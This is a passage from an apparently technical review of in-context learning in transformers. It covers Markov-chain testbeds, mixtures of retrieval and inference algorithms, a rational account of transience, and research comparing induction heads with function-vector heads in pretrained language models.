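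The list is impressive, but the diversity threshold and transience came from other testbeds, so reproducing them shows that results agree across testbeds, not with a language model. The two results about labels rest on a loose analogy. Min and colleagues' random labels left the inputs and layout intact, whereas shuffling a Markov sequence preserves only how often each state appears.

The early rise in error is a closer match, but Xie and colleagues' explanation for GINC can't apply here, because the Markov sequences have no separators or unnatural joins. Instead, as context grows, a model trained on few chains puts more and more weight on one of them, even when none of them produced the sequence. With ten states, the most similar training chain usually predicts a new chain less well than the average of all the training chains does, so the model's predictions get worse. With still more context,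 the model relies more on counting and its predictions improve again. Either of these causes, or something else, could explain GPT-3's one-shot drop on LAMBADA.

### Four candidate algorithms

Park and colleagues explain the model's behavior with four algorithms. Two use retrieval, which means identifying the training chains that probably produced the sequence and averaging their predictions. The other two use inference, which relies on frequencies in the sequence itself instead of the training chains. Each pair has one algorithm that uses only how often single states occur (unigrams) and one that uses how often one state follows another (bigrams).

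For retrieval, the weight of training chain *n* after the states *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ is proportional to

single states: *p*ₙ × πₙ(*x*₁) × πₙ(*x*₂) × … × πₙ(*x*ₜ)

pairs: *p*ₙ × *T*ₙ(*x*₁, *x*₂) × *T*ₙ(*x*₂, *x*₃) × … × *T*ₙ(*x*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

Here *p*ₙ is the chain's prior probability, πₙ(*x*) is the long-run share of time it spends in state *x*, and *T*ₙ(*x*, *y*) is its probability of moving from *x* to *y*. Both retrieval algorithms then average the chains' transition probabilities out of the current state. Single-state inference gives each state a probability equal to its share of the sequence so far. Pair inference is the smoothed count rule.

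Suppose the training set contains only two chains, each with states A and B. One stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and the other switches with probability 0.9. After the sequence ABABAABABA, the four algorithms give four different probabilities that B comes next:

| Algorithm | After ABABAABABA | After AAAAABBBBA |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state retrieval | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Pair retrieval | 0.90 | 0.10 |
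| Single-state inference | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Pair inference | 0.71 | 0.29 |

Both chains spend half their time in each state, so single-state retrieval can't distinguish them and averages 0.1 and 0.9. Pair retrieval assigns almost all the probability to the switching chain for the first sequence.

The second sequence contains the same letters in a different order, so only the algorithms that use pairs change their answers. The shuffling test uses this difference. The researchers shuffle the context and measure how much the model's error increases. A large increase indicates that the model uses pairs.

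Shuffling doesn't separate retrieval from inference, so they use a second test. They give the model a sequence from a new chain and work out the transition probabilities implied by its predictions. They then compare these with those of the training chains and of an equally large set of freshly drawn chains. The implied probabilities should be about equally close to both sets if the model uses inference, and closer to the training chains if it uses retrieval.

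Together, the tests divide the experiments into four regions, which Park and colleagues call algorithmic phases. Models trained on few chains end up using retrieval, while models trained on many chains use inference. With enough training, both rely on pairs of states. With 64 chains, the model moves from single-state inference to pair inference and then, after about 1,000 steps, slowly to pair retrieval.

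This explains transience. Pair retrieval predicts the training chains best, so training eventually favors it, although it does badly on new chains. The researchers showed the effect with a context that repeated 0, 1, 2. During the pair-inference phase, the model continued the pattern with 100% accuracy. Once pair retrieval had replaced pair inference, the model followed the most similar training chain instead, and its accuracy fell to a third.

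### Fitting a mixture to the outputs

Near the boundaries between phases, no single algorithm describes the model well. The researchers therefore fitted a weighted mixture of all four. At each stage of training, and for each number of chains, they chose the weights *w*ₐ that minimize the average of

[*p*(model) − Σ *w*ₐ *p*(algorithm *a*)]²

where the weights can't be negative and must sum to 1. They fitted them on sequences from the training chains.

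The mixture describes the outputs very closely, with a remaining squared error of about 0.001 in most settings and about 0.005 at the boundaries. For comparison, assigning each of the ten states a probability of 0.1 would give a squared error of about 0.08 against the true transition probabilities.

A flexible mixture might fit anything, so the researchers repeated the analysis with four arbitrary predictors. For example, one always used the same random transition matrix, and another always predicted state 0. The fitted weights stayed roughly constant during training, with no phases. When the mixture included all eight predictors, the arbitrary ones got weights near zero everywhere. This control makes it unlikely that the phases are an artifact of the fitting method, but it doesn't rule out a better set of algorithms, because it tested only four arbitrary alternatives.

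The weights also predicted how error on new chains would rise and fall during training, even though they were fitted only on training chains. The predicted error was consistently slightly too high. Park and colleagues suggest that known chains may trigger pair retrieval more strongly than new ones. If so, the weights depend on the input, and using a single set of weights for each stage of training is only an approximation. Their explanation of the early rise in error also requires the weights to change with context length.

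A mixture can also fit the output of an algorithm that isn't a mixture. In the two-chain example, B followed A in four of five cases, so raw counting gives B a probability of 0.80. A mixture with weights of 0.46 on pair retrieval and 0.54 on pair inference gives the same probability. Fitting many sequences at once, as the researchers did with 300 chains, makes such coincidences much less likely, but even a perfect fit wouldn't establish the mechanism.

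### Predicting behavior without looking inside

The mixture fit describes a trained model but doesn't explain why the weights change as they do. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* offers an explanation based on rational analysis, an approach from cognitive science that treats a learner's behavior as the best possible adaptation to its environment, given its limitations. The paper assumes two limitations: transformers are biased toward simple solutions, and they learn less from each example than an ideal Bayesian learner would.

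The account uses two predictors. The memorizing predictor has a prior that contains only the training tasks, and the generalizing predictor has a prior over all the tasks that the data-generating program could have drawn. Both are Bayesian, and so is the way the account combines them. After *N* training steps, the log odds of the memorizing predictor against the generalizing one are

γ*N*^(1−α) × Δ*L* − Δ*K*

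Δ*L* is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss, and Δ*K* is its additional complexity. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed each predictor's code and stored data with standard software and measured the compressed size. They raised these sizes to a power β before comparing them. The memorizing predictor has to store every training task, so its complexity grows with the number of tasks.

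Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the account favors the generalizing predictor. As *N* grows, the evidence from the training loss can outweigh the complexity penalty, and the model becomes a memorizer. The switch should come when the two terms are equal:

*N* = (Δ*K* / γΔ*L*)^(1/(1−α))

If α were 0.5, doubling the complexity penalty would quadruple the time until the switch. The account therefore predicts that the time until transience grows faster than the number of tasks. The experimental results matched this prediction, although the last two observed switches deviated from the predicted curve.

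The researchers tested the rational account on linear regression, a classification task, and a simplified version of the Markov task in which only the frequencies of single states matter. They fitted α, β and γ to the model's outputs in 80% of the training conditions and kept the rest for testing. Across 72 combinations of task and model settings, the predictions explained an average of 97% of the variance in the regression outputs and agreed with the classification outputs 92% of the time. In the simplified Markov task, the average rank correlation was 0.97. The rational account needs only three fitted values, while the mixture fit of Park and colleagues would have needed over 900 for many of these combinations because it uses separate weights for every stage of training and number of tasks.

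These results support the view that we may not need to know a network's mechanism to predict and explain what it learns. The structure of the data and a few general facts about how networks learn may be enough. Transience is a good example because it occurred even in a one-layer transformer where induction heads never formed. An explanation based on induction heads would miss what that case has in common with the others. The LSTM's success on GINC and the MLPs' success on regression also support this view.

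The account has limits even as a description of behavior. It applies only after some initial training, and the researchers hadn't tested it on the full Markov task with its four algorithms. They refitted the three values for each combination of settings, and β fell as the feedforward layers became wider. The complexity measure failed in three of the classification settings. Code that copies a label from the context is short, but the transformers behaved as if memorizing a few items were much simpler, so the researchers multiplied the code size of the generalizing predictor by five. How hard an algorithm is for a transformer depends on how a transformer would carry it out, so applying the account to new cases may require some knowledge of mechanism. The researchers left connecting the account to mechanism for future work.

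Similar models can also describe pretrained language models. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Bayesian model to the answers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The Bayesian model's predictions for held-out conditions had an average correlation of 0.98 with Llama's probabilities. As with the curves that Arora and colleagues compared, a close fit doesn't show that the Bayesian form is correct.

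### The same task in Llama

Park and colleagues also ran their task on pretrained language models, which few testbed studies do. They gave Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters sequences from random ten-state chains, written as the digits 0 to 9 separated by commas, and considered only the probabilities of the ten digits. With a simple prompt that didn't mention Markov chains, the models' error fell between the errors of single-state inference and pair inference. Larger models did better. Telling the 70-billion-parameter model that the sequence was Markovian reduced its error considerably. The testbed can't reproduce this effect because its model can't read instructions.

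An error between those of two algorithms doesn't imply that Llama mixes them. A model that counted pairs only in the most recent part of the context could have the same error, as could one that counted all pairs inaccurately. Fitting the mixture to Llama's individual predictions would be more informative than comparing average errors.

The test also leaves out retrieval, since Llama had presumably never seen these random chains and had nothing to retrieve. Four of the six phenomena, including the diversity threshold and transience, depend on a shift between retrieval and inference. The Llama results support the modest claim that language models can use pair statistics from a new sequence, but they provide no evidence that retrieval and inference also compete in language models.

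The researchers leave reverse engineering Llama's algorithms to future work. They give the example of decomposing Llama's outputs as they did the small model's, which would still be an analysis of behavior.

A behavioral comparison can still pick out the same algorithm as an intervention, at least where the candidates make clearly different predictions. On hidden Markov sequences, the outputs of Qwen-3-1.7B and the patching experiments of Dai and colleagues both pointed to prediction from a short window. Where hidden states changed slowly and tokens were noisy, Qwen's performance came close to that of the short-window predictor by the 64th token, while pair counting still lagged behind at the 4,096th.

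### Whether the findings carry over

Park and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is a mixture of algorithms rather than a single ability, and that claims about it which hold in every setting may be impossible. Their experiments with other designs support the second part well:

- Making the residual stream four times as wide raised the number of training chains needed for pair inference from 64 to 1,024.
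- With two states per chain instead of ten, pair inference almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains.
- Using learned position encodings raised the threshold from 64 chains to 256.
- Shrinking the feedforward layers to a sixteenth of their usual width lowered it to 32.
- Using one attention head or 16 made little difference.

Even the way researchers compare models can reverse a finding. Larger models were better than smaller ones at inferring new chains when all trained for 10,000 steps, but worse when all used the same amount of computation. Park and colleagues consider the second comparison the proper one and argue that unequal computation explains an earlier report that larger models generalize better in context. But small models train for far more steps when computation is equal, so neither comparison isolates the effect of size.

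This sensitivity also limits what we can learn about language models from the testbed. If a fourfold change in width moves the threshold by a factor of 16, we can't use the threshold in a two-layer model to predict much about where it would be in Llama, or whether Llama has one. The general explanation is more likely to carry over. Training can favor one algorithm early because it is easy to learn and another later because it fits the training data better, and this could happen in many kinds of network. Researchers would still have to show that it happens in a language model.

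The claim that in-context learning is a mixture is well supported as a description of this model's outputs, but as a claim about mechanism it needs other evidence. For instance, when the fitted weight of pair inference falls to zero, the circuit responsible may have disappeared, or it may still exist without affecting the answer. Park and colleagues raise this question, which outputs alone can't settle, and leave causal tests of the network's internals for later work. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, have since reproduced the four phases and traced a circuit for each, so in this testbed the behavioral categories do seem to correspond to differences inside the network.

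## Induction heads and function vectors in pretrained language models

Gibson and colleagues traced circuits in a small transformer trained on Markov chains. To judge whether language models contain similar circuits, we need to know what language models use to learn in context. There is most evidence for two kinds of attention head, induction heads and function-vector heads. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the demonstrations show. Researchers have credited each kind with driving in-context learning, partly because they measured different behaviors and called them all in-context learning.

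### The induction circuit and its score

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large transformers. One of their examples is the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel, where "Mrs" appears twice, followed by "Dursley" both times. A previous-token head copies information about "Mrs" to the position of each "Dursley". At the third "Mrs", an induction head uses that information to attend to "Dursley" and raise its probability. This makes the prediction worse here, because the text continues with "Potter". Models that had just formed induction heads became worse at predicting "Potter" and better at completing names that the passage repeats.

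They define an induction head as one that does two things on a repeated sequence of random tokens. It attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, which they call prefix matching, and it raises that token's probability, which they call copying. The usual induction score measures only prefix matching. It is the attention score that Gonon and colleagues used in their testbed, calculated on a random sequence shown twice. Many studies use a sequence of 50 tokens, but *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses 1,000. An untrained head would score about 0.014 on the shorter sequence and 0.0007 on the longer one, so low scores from studies with different sequence lengths aren't comparable.

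Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much easier later tokens are to predict than earlier ones:

later-token gain = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

In models with more than one layer, this gain jumped from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 nats early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, on a geometric average. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another head's output, formed no induction heads and showed little gain.

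Two interventions made the link more convincing. In the first, the researchers changed the architecture so that each attention key could mix in the previous token's key, which replaced the function of a previous-token head. One-layer models then showed the jump too, and deeper models showed it earlier. In the second, they removed heads from small trained models. In models without feedforward layers, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the later-token gain.

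Olsson and colleagues had no such ablations for their largest models, and they describe the evidence there as correlational. They also raise a good alternative explanation, which is that models might learn at this point to combine layers in general, producing induction heads and other mechanisms at the same time. Their case for large models rests partly on the idea that induction heads also do "fuzzy" matching, in which similar tokens count as matches. This could help with translation, where literal copying would be of little use.

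In large models, the circuit probably also has more than two parts. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "context-matching heads", whose outputs reveal which hidden set of transition rules a sequence follows. Disabling these heads made the models' predictions much worse than disabling equally many random heads did, and it made the induction heads attend to the right tokens less often.

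### Removing induction heads from larger models

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, ablated attention heads in two larger models, Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads), and measured few-shot accuracy. They ranked the heads by induction score and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with average outputs. As a control, they did the same to random heads in the same layers.

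Some of their tasks used patterns that a model was unlikely to have learned in training. In the repetition task, a repeating sequence such as "X H X H" has the label "Foo", and a sequence that doesn't repeat has the label "Bar". In the word-pair task, a fruit followed by an animal has one label, and a piece of furniture followed by a profession has the other. The table shows accuracy with ten demonstrations. Guessing would give about 50%.

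| Task and model | Intact | 1% induction | 1% random | 3% induction | 3% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition, Llama-3-8B | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Repetition, InternLM2-20B | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama-3-8B | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2-20B | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing about ten of Llama's heads lowered its performance on the repetition task most of the way to chance. The effect was similar on ordinary language tasks. On SUBJ, which asks whether a sentence is subjective, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut Llama's benefit from ten demonstrations by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads.

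Crosbie and Shutova also kept the heads but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Doing this to 1% of heads hurt performance about as much as removing them. This shows that the attention pattern matters, but not that the heads use it for copying. In the repetition task, the blocked tokens were labels, line breaks and colons. A head that uses the labels to identify the task would also fail if it couldn't attend to them.

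### How researchers find function-vector heads

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for heads that carry information about the task itself. Their tasks include giving the opposite of a word, the capital of a country or the French translation of an English word. The correct answer usually isn't in the prompt, so the model can't copy it.

Their method has three steps. They first run the model on many few-shot prompts for one task and average each head's output at the last token. Write *ā*(*h*, *task*) for this average. Next, they shuffle the answers in the demonstrations, so that an antonym prompt might pair "hot" with "small" and "big" with "cold". The model then has much less information about how inputs relate to answers. Finally, they run the model on the shuffled prompt, replace the output of one head with its average from the intact prompts,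 and measure how much the probability of the right answer recovers:

effect(*h*) = P(right answer | shuffled prompt, output of *h* set to *ā*(*h*, *task*)) − P(right answer | shuffled prompt)

The function-vector score of a head is its average effect over many prompts and tasks. To take invented numbers, if the shuffled prompt gives "dirty" a probability of 0.10 as the opposite of "clean", and patching one head raises it to 0.16, the effect is 0.06. The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads:

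*v*(*task*) = Σ *ā*(*h*, *task*), summed over the top heads *h*

Todd and colleagues used the top ten of 448 heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They added the resulting vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, counting only queries that the model answers correctly with ten intact demonstrations.

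| Model | No demonstrations | With vector | Shuffled demonstrations | With vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion) | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J continued a sentence beginning 'The word "x" means', it produced the word's antonym 1.5% of the time without the vector and 55.2% with it. Adding the vector in late layers had little effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in the layers that follow rather than supplying the answer itself.

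The score can miss heads that contribute to few-shot accuracy. Shuffled demonstrations still show the format and the kind of answer that the task requires, which may be why GPT-J answers 39.1% of the queries correctly with them. A head that carries only this information has about the same output on intact and shuffled prompts, so it would get a low score. Yet the random-label results of Min and colleagues suggest that this information accounts for a large part of few-shot accuracy on some tasks.

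Hendel, Geva and Globerson described a closely related representation, the task vector, in the same year. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that researchers take a task vector directly from the residual stream, without first selecting heads that have a causal effect. A task vector therefore shows where the model holds task information, but not which heads put it there. Todd and colleagues tried a similar whole-layer average in GPT-J and reached 9.5% accuracy without demonstrations, compared with 57.5% for the function vector.

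### Separating the two kinds of head

By 2024, there was causal evidence for both induction heads and function-vector heads, but nobody had compared them systematically. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated an induction score and a function-vector score for every head, then compared the top 2% on each. In seven models, no head was in both groups, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15%. Function-vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

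The two scores were still related. In most models, the top function-vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score, and the top induction heads ranked about as high on the function-vector score. Removing the heads with the highest induction scores therefore also removes some that carry task information. Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads.

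They then tested accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each, removing between 1% and 20% of the heads. Without the control, removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random ones, as Crosbie and Shutova had found. With the control, in models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy only about as much as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still caused a large drop. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, removing either kind of head had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy, and the gap generally widened as models grew.

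This is good evidence that the larger models depend more on function-vector heads for these tasks. It doesn't show that induction heads play no part, since other heads might take over when researchers remove the induction heads. Crosbie and Shutova's results may be due to overlap between the two kinds of head, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest, but they may also be due to the choice of tasks. "Foo" and "Bar" appear in the prompt, so a model can answer by copying one of them, whereas many of the tasks in the later study, such as translation, require a word that the prompt doesn't contain. Repeating the "Foo" and "Bar" experiments with the overlap controlled would help to separate these explanations.

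### Later-token loss and few-shot accuracy

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the most important reason for the disagreement. Olsson and colleagues measured later-token gain, while most other researchers mean few-shot accuracy by in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt measured both and got opposite results. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced later-token gain more than removing function-vector heads did, although the difference shrank as models got larger. In the smallest models, removing either kind of head affected later-token gain little more than removing random heads did.

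Olsson and colleagues knew the two measures were different but expected them to be correlated on average. They can diverge because later-token gain is a difference between two losses. If removing function-vector heads raises the loss by 0.30 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the gain stays the same, even though the model is worse at both positions. If removing induction heads raises the loss by 0.05 nats at the 50th token and 0.20 at the 500th, the gain falls by 0.15, even though the loss rises less at both positions than it does when function-vector heads are removed.

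The numbers are invented, but something similar happens in a real model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile et al., 2026) repeated the comparison in a standard 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads again had the larger effect on few-shot performance, and removing induction heads had the larger effect on later-token gain. After the first few tokens, the damage to predictions from removing function-vector heads largely leveled off, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing with position. But in the standard model, removing function-vector heads did more harm even at late positions. So a larger effect on later-token gain doesn't mean that a kind of head matters more for predicting later tokens.

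Kapl and colleagues also trained two variants on the same text. One started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers during training, and the other ran the same block of eight layers twice in each forward pass. Both relied more on induction heads than the standard model did. In the grown model, ten of the 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. In both variants, induction heads eventually mattered more than function-vector heads for late tokens, but function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot performance. The balance between the two mechanisms therefore depends on both how a model gets its depth and its size.

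### Function-vector heads that begin as induction heads

Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven models from Pythia, a family of open models with saved checkpoints. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the heads that ended up with high function-vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which declined as their function-vector scores rose. They found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

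They consider two explanations. Induction may be an early stage that helps a model learn the more useful function-vector mechanism. Or function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, and their induction scores fall as their attention becomes more varied. They favor the first explanation because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still hurts performance a lot. But the first explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Removing heads from a finished model also can't show whether induction was a necessary stage. Testing that requires suppressing copying during training.

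Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads appeared. Induction heads may therefore matter for few-shot prompting early in training and much less at the end. Olsson and colleagues allowed for this possibility, noting that their case was stronger for the moment of the jump than for fully trained models. A briefly trained testbed might match an early checkpoint of a language model better than the final one.

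### Induction over abstract variables

Induction heads and function-vector heads may differ less in kind than their scores suggest. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) studied how Llama3-70B continues patterns of arbitrary words. In an ABA pattern, the third word repeats the first, and in an ABB pattern it repeats the second. After two complete examples, the model finished a third correctly 95% of the time.

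To find heads that represent the pattern separately from the words, they patched head outputs between prompts with the same correct answer but different patterns. For example, the correct answer is "pen" both for a prompt that follows ABA and ends with "pen road" and for one that follows ABB and ends with "road pen". If a head's output from the second prompt carries the ABB pattern, inserting it into the first should make the model answer "road". Neither original prompt has that answer, so a head that only carries the word "pen" can't produce this effect.

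Yang and colleagues describe three stages. Heads in early layers represent each word by its role in the pattern, "symbolic induction heads" in the middle layers predict the next role, and heads in later layers retrieve the word with that role. Across all heads, the symbolic induction score had a correlation of only 0.13 with the ordinary induction score, but 0.82 with the function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same heads.

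They calculated the function-vector score on the same ABA and ABB tasks, and both scores measure the effect of patching a head at the last token, so some correlation is expected. It might be lower if the function-vector scores came from translation or antonym tasks. Still, the result suggests a sensible way to reconcile the two accounts. Olsson and colleagues may have been right that language models perform an abstract kind of induction, but in this model the heads that do it are mostly different from those that copy literal tokens.

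Other heads also carry task information, so the standard list of function-vector heads does not fully account for how a model represents tasks. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies how models learn from examples to give sums that are one too high. It identifies heads that supply the extra "+1" in Llama-3 8B, Llama-2 7B and Mistral 7B, and these are separate from the standard function-vector heads. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) identifies a set of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that produce task representations but hardly overlap with the top 20 function-vector heads.

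### Heads that work against the right answer

Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, found that some task-sensitive heads consistently push a model away from the right answer. Wang called these heads "cancellers" and the ones that support the right answer "writers." The experiments used three Pythia models with 410 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt had four pairs of digits labeled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7.

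Removing the cancellers raised accuracy in all six combinations of model and rule type, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. However, the intact models could barely do the tasks, scoring only 54.6% to 60.8% with two possible answers, and cancellers may matter less in models that perform better. Wang also chose the heads by a different method from the standard function-vector score, which selects heads with large positive effects and would probably leave out most cancellers.

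Ablating heads together can hide opposing effects. In the 410-million-parameter model, on one type of rule, removing the writers lowered the log odds of the right label by 0.25, and removing the cancellers raised them by 0.29. Removing both groups together barely changed them, so someone who had tried only that might have concluded that these heads did nothing. The near-random effect of removing induction heads from larger models could in principle hide a similar cancellation, although there is no direct evidence of this.

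A head's role can also change with the task. Removing the heads that act as cancellers on this type of rule made the same model much worse at antonyms. Researchers couldn't observe this change in a testbed with only one type of task.

### Vectors that steer but are hard to read

If function vectors contained the answer, we should be able to read that answer from the model's internal state. Nadaf tested this in *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) on 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf's vectors are differences between average residual-stream states with and without demonstrations, so they are closer to task vectors than to the sums of head outputs that Todd and colleagues used. To read the state at each layer, Nadaf used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate state into token probabilities as if it were the final state.

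In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, adding the vector worked, but the lens couldn't find the answer at any layer when the model was run without demonstrations. The most striking case was naming capitals with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector gave 88% accuracy but the right answer was among the lens's ten most probable tokens at most 5.6% of the time. A small neural network trained to read the states recovered the answer in five of the ten cases. The vectors mostly translated into incoherent lists of tokens, even on tasks where they worked over 90% of the time. This supports Todd and colleagues' view that a vector triggers a computation rather than containing its result.

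Part of the gap may come from the scoring. Steering on this task counted as successful if the answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, but the lens checked only the next token. At the last layer, the lens gives the model's own next-token probabilities, so it should have found the right capital there if the steered model usually named it immediately. Yet even with the vector added, the lens found the right capital at most 7.8% of the time. The evidence that vectors work like instructions is therefore stronger than the exact count of unreadable cases.

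### Vectors that depend on the prompt's format

A function vector for antonyms might represent the idea of opposites in general, or only a procedure for answering one type of prompt. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared function vectors for seven relations in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. The vectors came from open-ended prompts in English, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. Two vectors for the same relation were nearly orthogonal when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts.

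The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts showed the same relation, even in different formats. They added up these heads' outputs to form "concept vectors". The concept-vector heads were in similar layers to the function-vector heads, but the top 20 heads in each group had at most four in common in any model.

In one example from Llama 3.1 70B, the prompt mixed antonyms with translation into French, and the query was "salty". An antonym function vector from open-ended English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. One from French prompts promoted the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and one from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. Concept vectors from the same three kinds of prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 49, 54 and 35 points respectively. In general,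 concept vectors had smaller effects than function vectors when the formats matched, but more consistent effects when they didn't.

Nadaf's results seem to conflict with this, since vectors transferred about equally well between prompts of the same style and of different styles. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, average accuracy was 42.4% within a style and 43.8% across styles. But these styles were all short open-ended prompts in English, such as "The opposite of X is" and "antonym(X) =". Opiełka and colleagues changed the language or the type of question, which also changes what the model has to output. Function vectors probably transfer much better across changes in wording than across changes in the form of the answer. The two studies also built their vectors differently, so a direct comparison would require testing both kinds of vector on both sets of prompts.

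### Choosing a target for a testbed

No single mechanism in language models accounts for all of in-context learning, so which mechanisms a testbed should reproduce depends on the behavior it is meant to explain and the size of the language model.

| Behavior | Size of language model | Mechanism to match |
|---|---|---|
| Later tokens become easier to predict | Above about 350 million parameters | Induction heads, though function-vector heads also affect late tokens |
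| Few-shot tasks of the kind Yin and Steinhardt tested | Above about 1 billion | Function-vector heads |
| The same few-shot tasks | About 70 million | Both kinds of head |
| Few-shot tasks with arbitrary labels | 8 to 20 billion | Heads with high induction scores, some of which may also carry task information |

The size limits are approximate because they come mainly from the Pythia and GPT-2 families, and because Kapl and colleagues showed that the balance can shift at a fixed size. Nobody has published a full comparison that controls for overlap in models well above 7 billion parameters, although function vectors do work in models with 70 billion.

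Gaussian Match-and-Copy and the Markov-chain testbeds are well suited to the first row, because their models have to find earlier matches and use what followed them. An induction circuit in such a testbed is a reason to expect a similar mechanism when a language model reads repetitive text. It is much weaker evidence of how a model with several billion parameters translates a word after ten demonstrations. To study that, a testbed would need several tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt, and its model would have to form a reusable representation of the task. Researchers have found task vectors in some small models, so this is possible.

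The comparison should use the effects of interventions rather than raw scores. In Llama 2 7B, function-vector scores are very low, but removing the highest-scoring heads still hurts few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads does. A convincing match would show that removing corresponding heads damages the same behavior in both models, with a control for heads that score highly on both the induction and function-vector measures. For function vectors, it should also show that a vector from one prompt makes each model perform the task in another, and that this effect weakens similarly in both models when the form of the answer changes.

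## Inside the Markov-chain testbed: two circuits for the same prediction

Markov-chain testbeds are small enough for researchers to trace a prediction from input to output. Edelman and colleagues examined the internal workings of transformers with two attention layers and no feedforward layers. They drew a new chain for every training sequence, so the models could not rely on memorized chains and had to learn from the transitions in each sequence.

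Training went through three stages. At first the models gave every state the same probability. Then they predicted each state in proportion to how often it had appeared. After a long plateau they switched quickly to counting transitions, which brought their loss close to that of the Bayes-optimal predictor. One-layer models never made this switch. The intermediate stage seems to delay learning. When single-state frequencies carried no information in the training data, models learned to count transitions much faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain.

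The attention weights started out uniform and changed along with the predictions. By the end of training, each token in the first layer attended to the token before it, and the last token in the second layer attended to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of its own state. These are the two steps of a statistical induction head. This network had no feedforward layers that could have produced the predictions another way, so the attention pattern is stronger evidence of how it makes predictions than it would be in a language model.

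### How an induction head can smooth its counts

The weights that Edelman and colleagues wrote down by hand give the raw frequency. In the two-state example where B followed A in three of four cases, that is 0.75, while the Bayes-optimal answer is 0.667. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, explain how a trained induction head can make up the difference. When only the latest state matters, their formula for the head's output reduces to

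P(*m*) = [*e*^κ/*k* + *e*^β *M*(*m*) + *R*(*m*)] / [*e*^κ + *e*^β *M* + *R*]

*M* is the number of matching positions, which come right after an earlier occurrence of the current state, and *R* is the number of other positions. *M*(*m*) and *R*(*m*) count only the positions that hold state *m*, and *k* is the number of states. β sets how much more strongly the head attends to matching positions than to the others, and κ sets how much it attends to a neutral marker at the start of the sequence.

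If β is very large, the other positions have almost no effect. If the marker then gets twice the weight of a matching position and there are two states, it adds one to each count, and the head outputs (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 0.667, the same as the smoothed count rule. Without a marker, a smaller β lets the other positions shift the output toward the overall frequencies.

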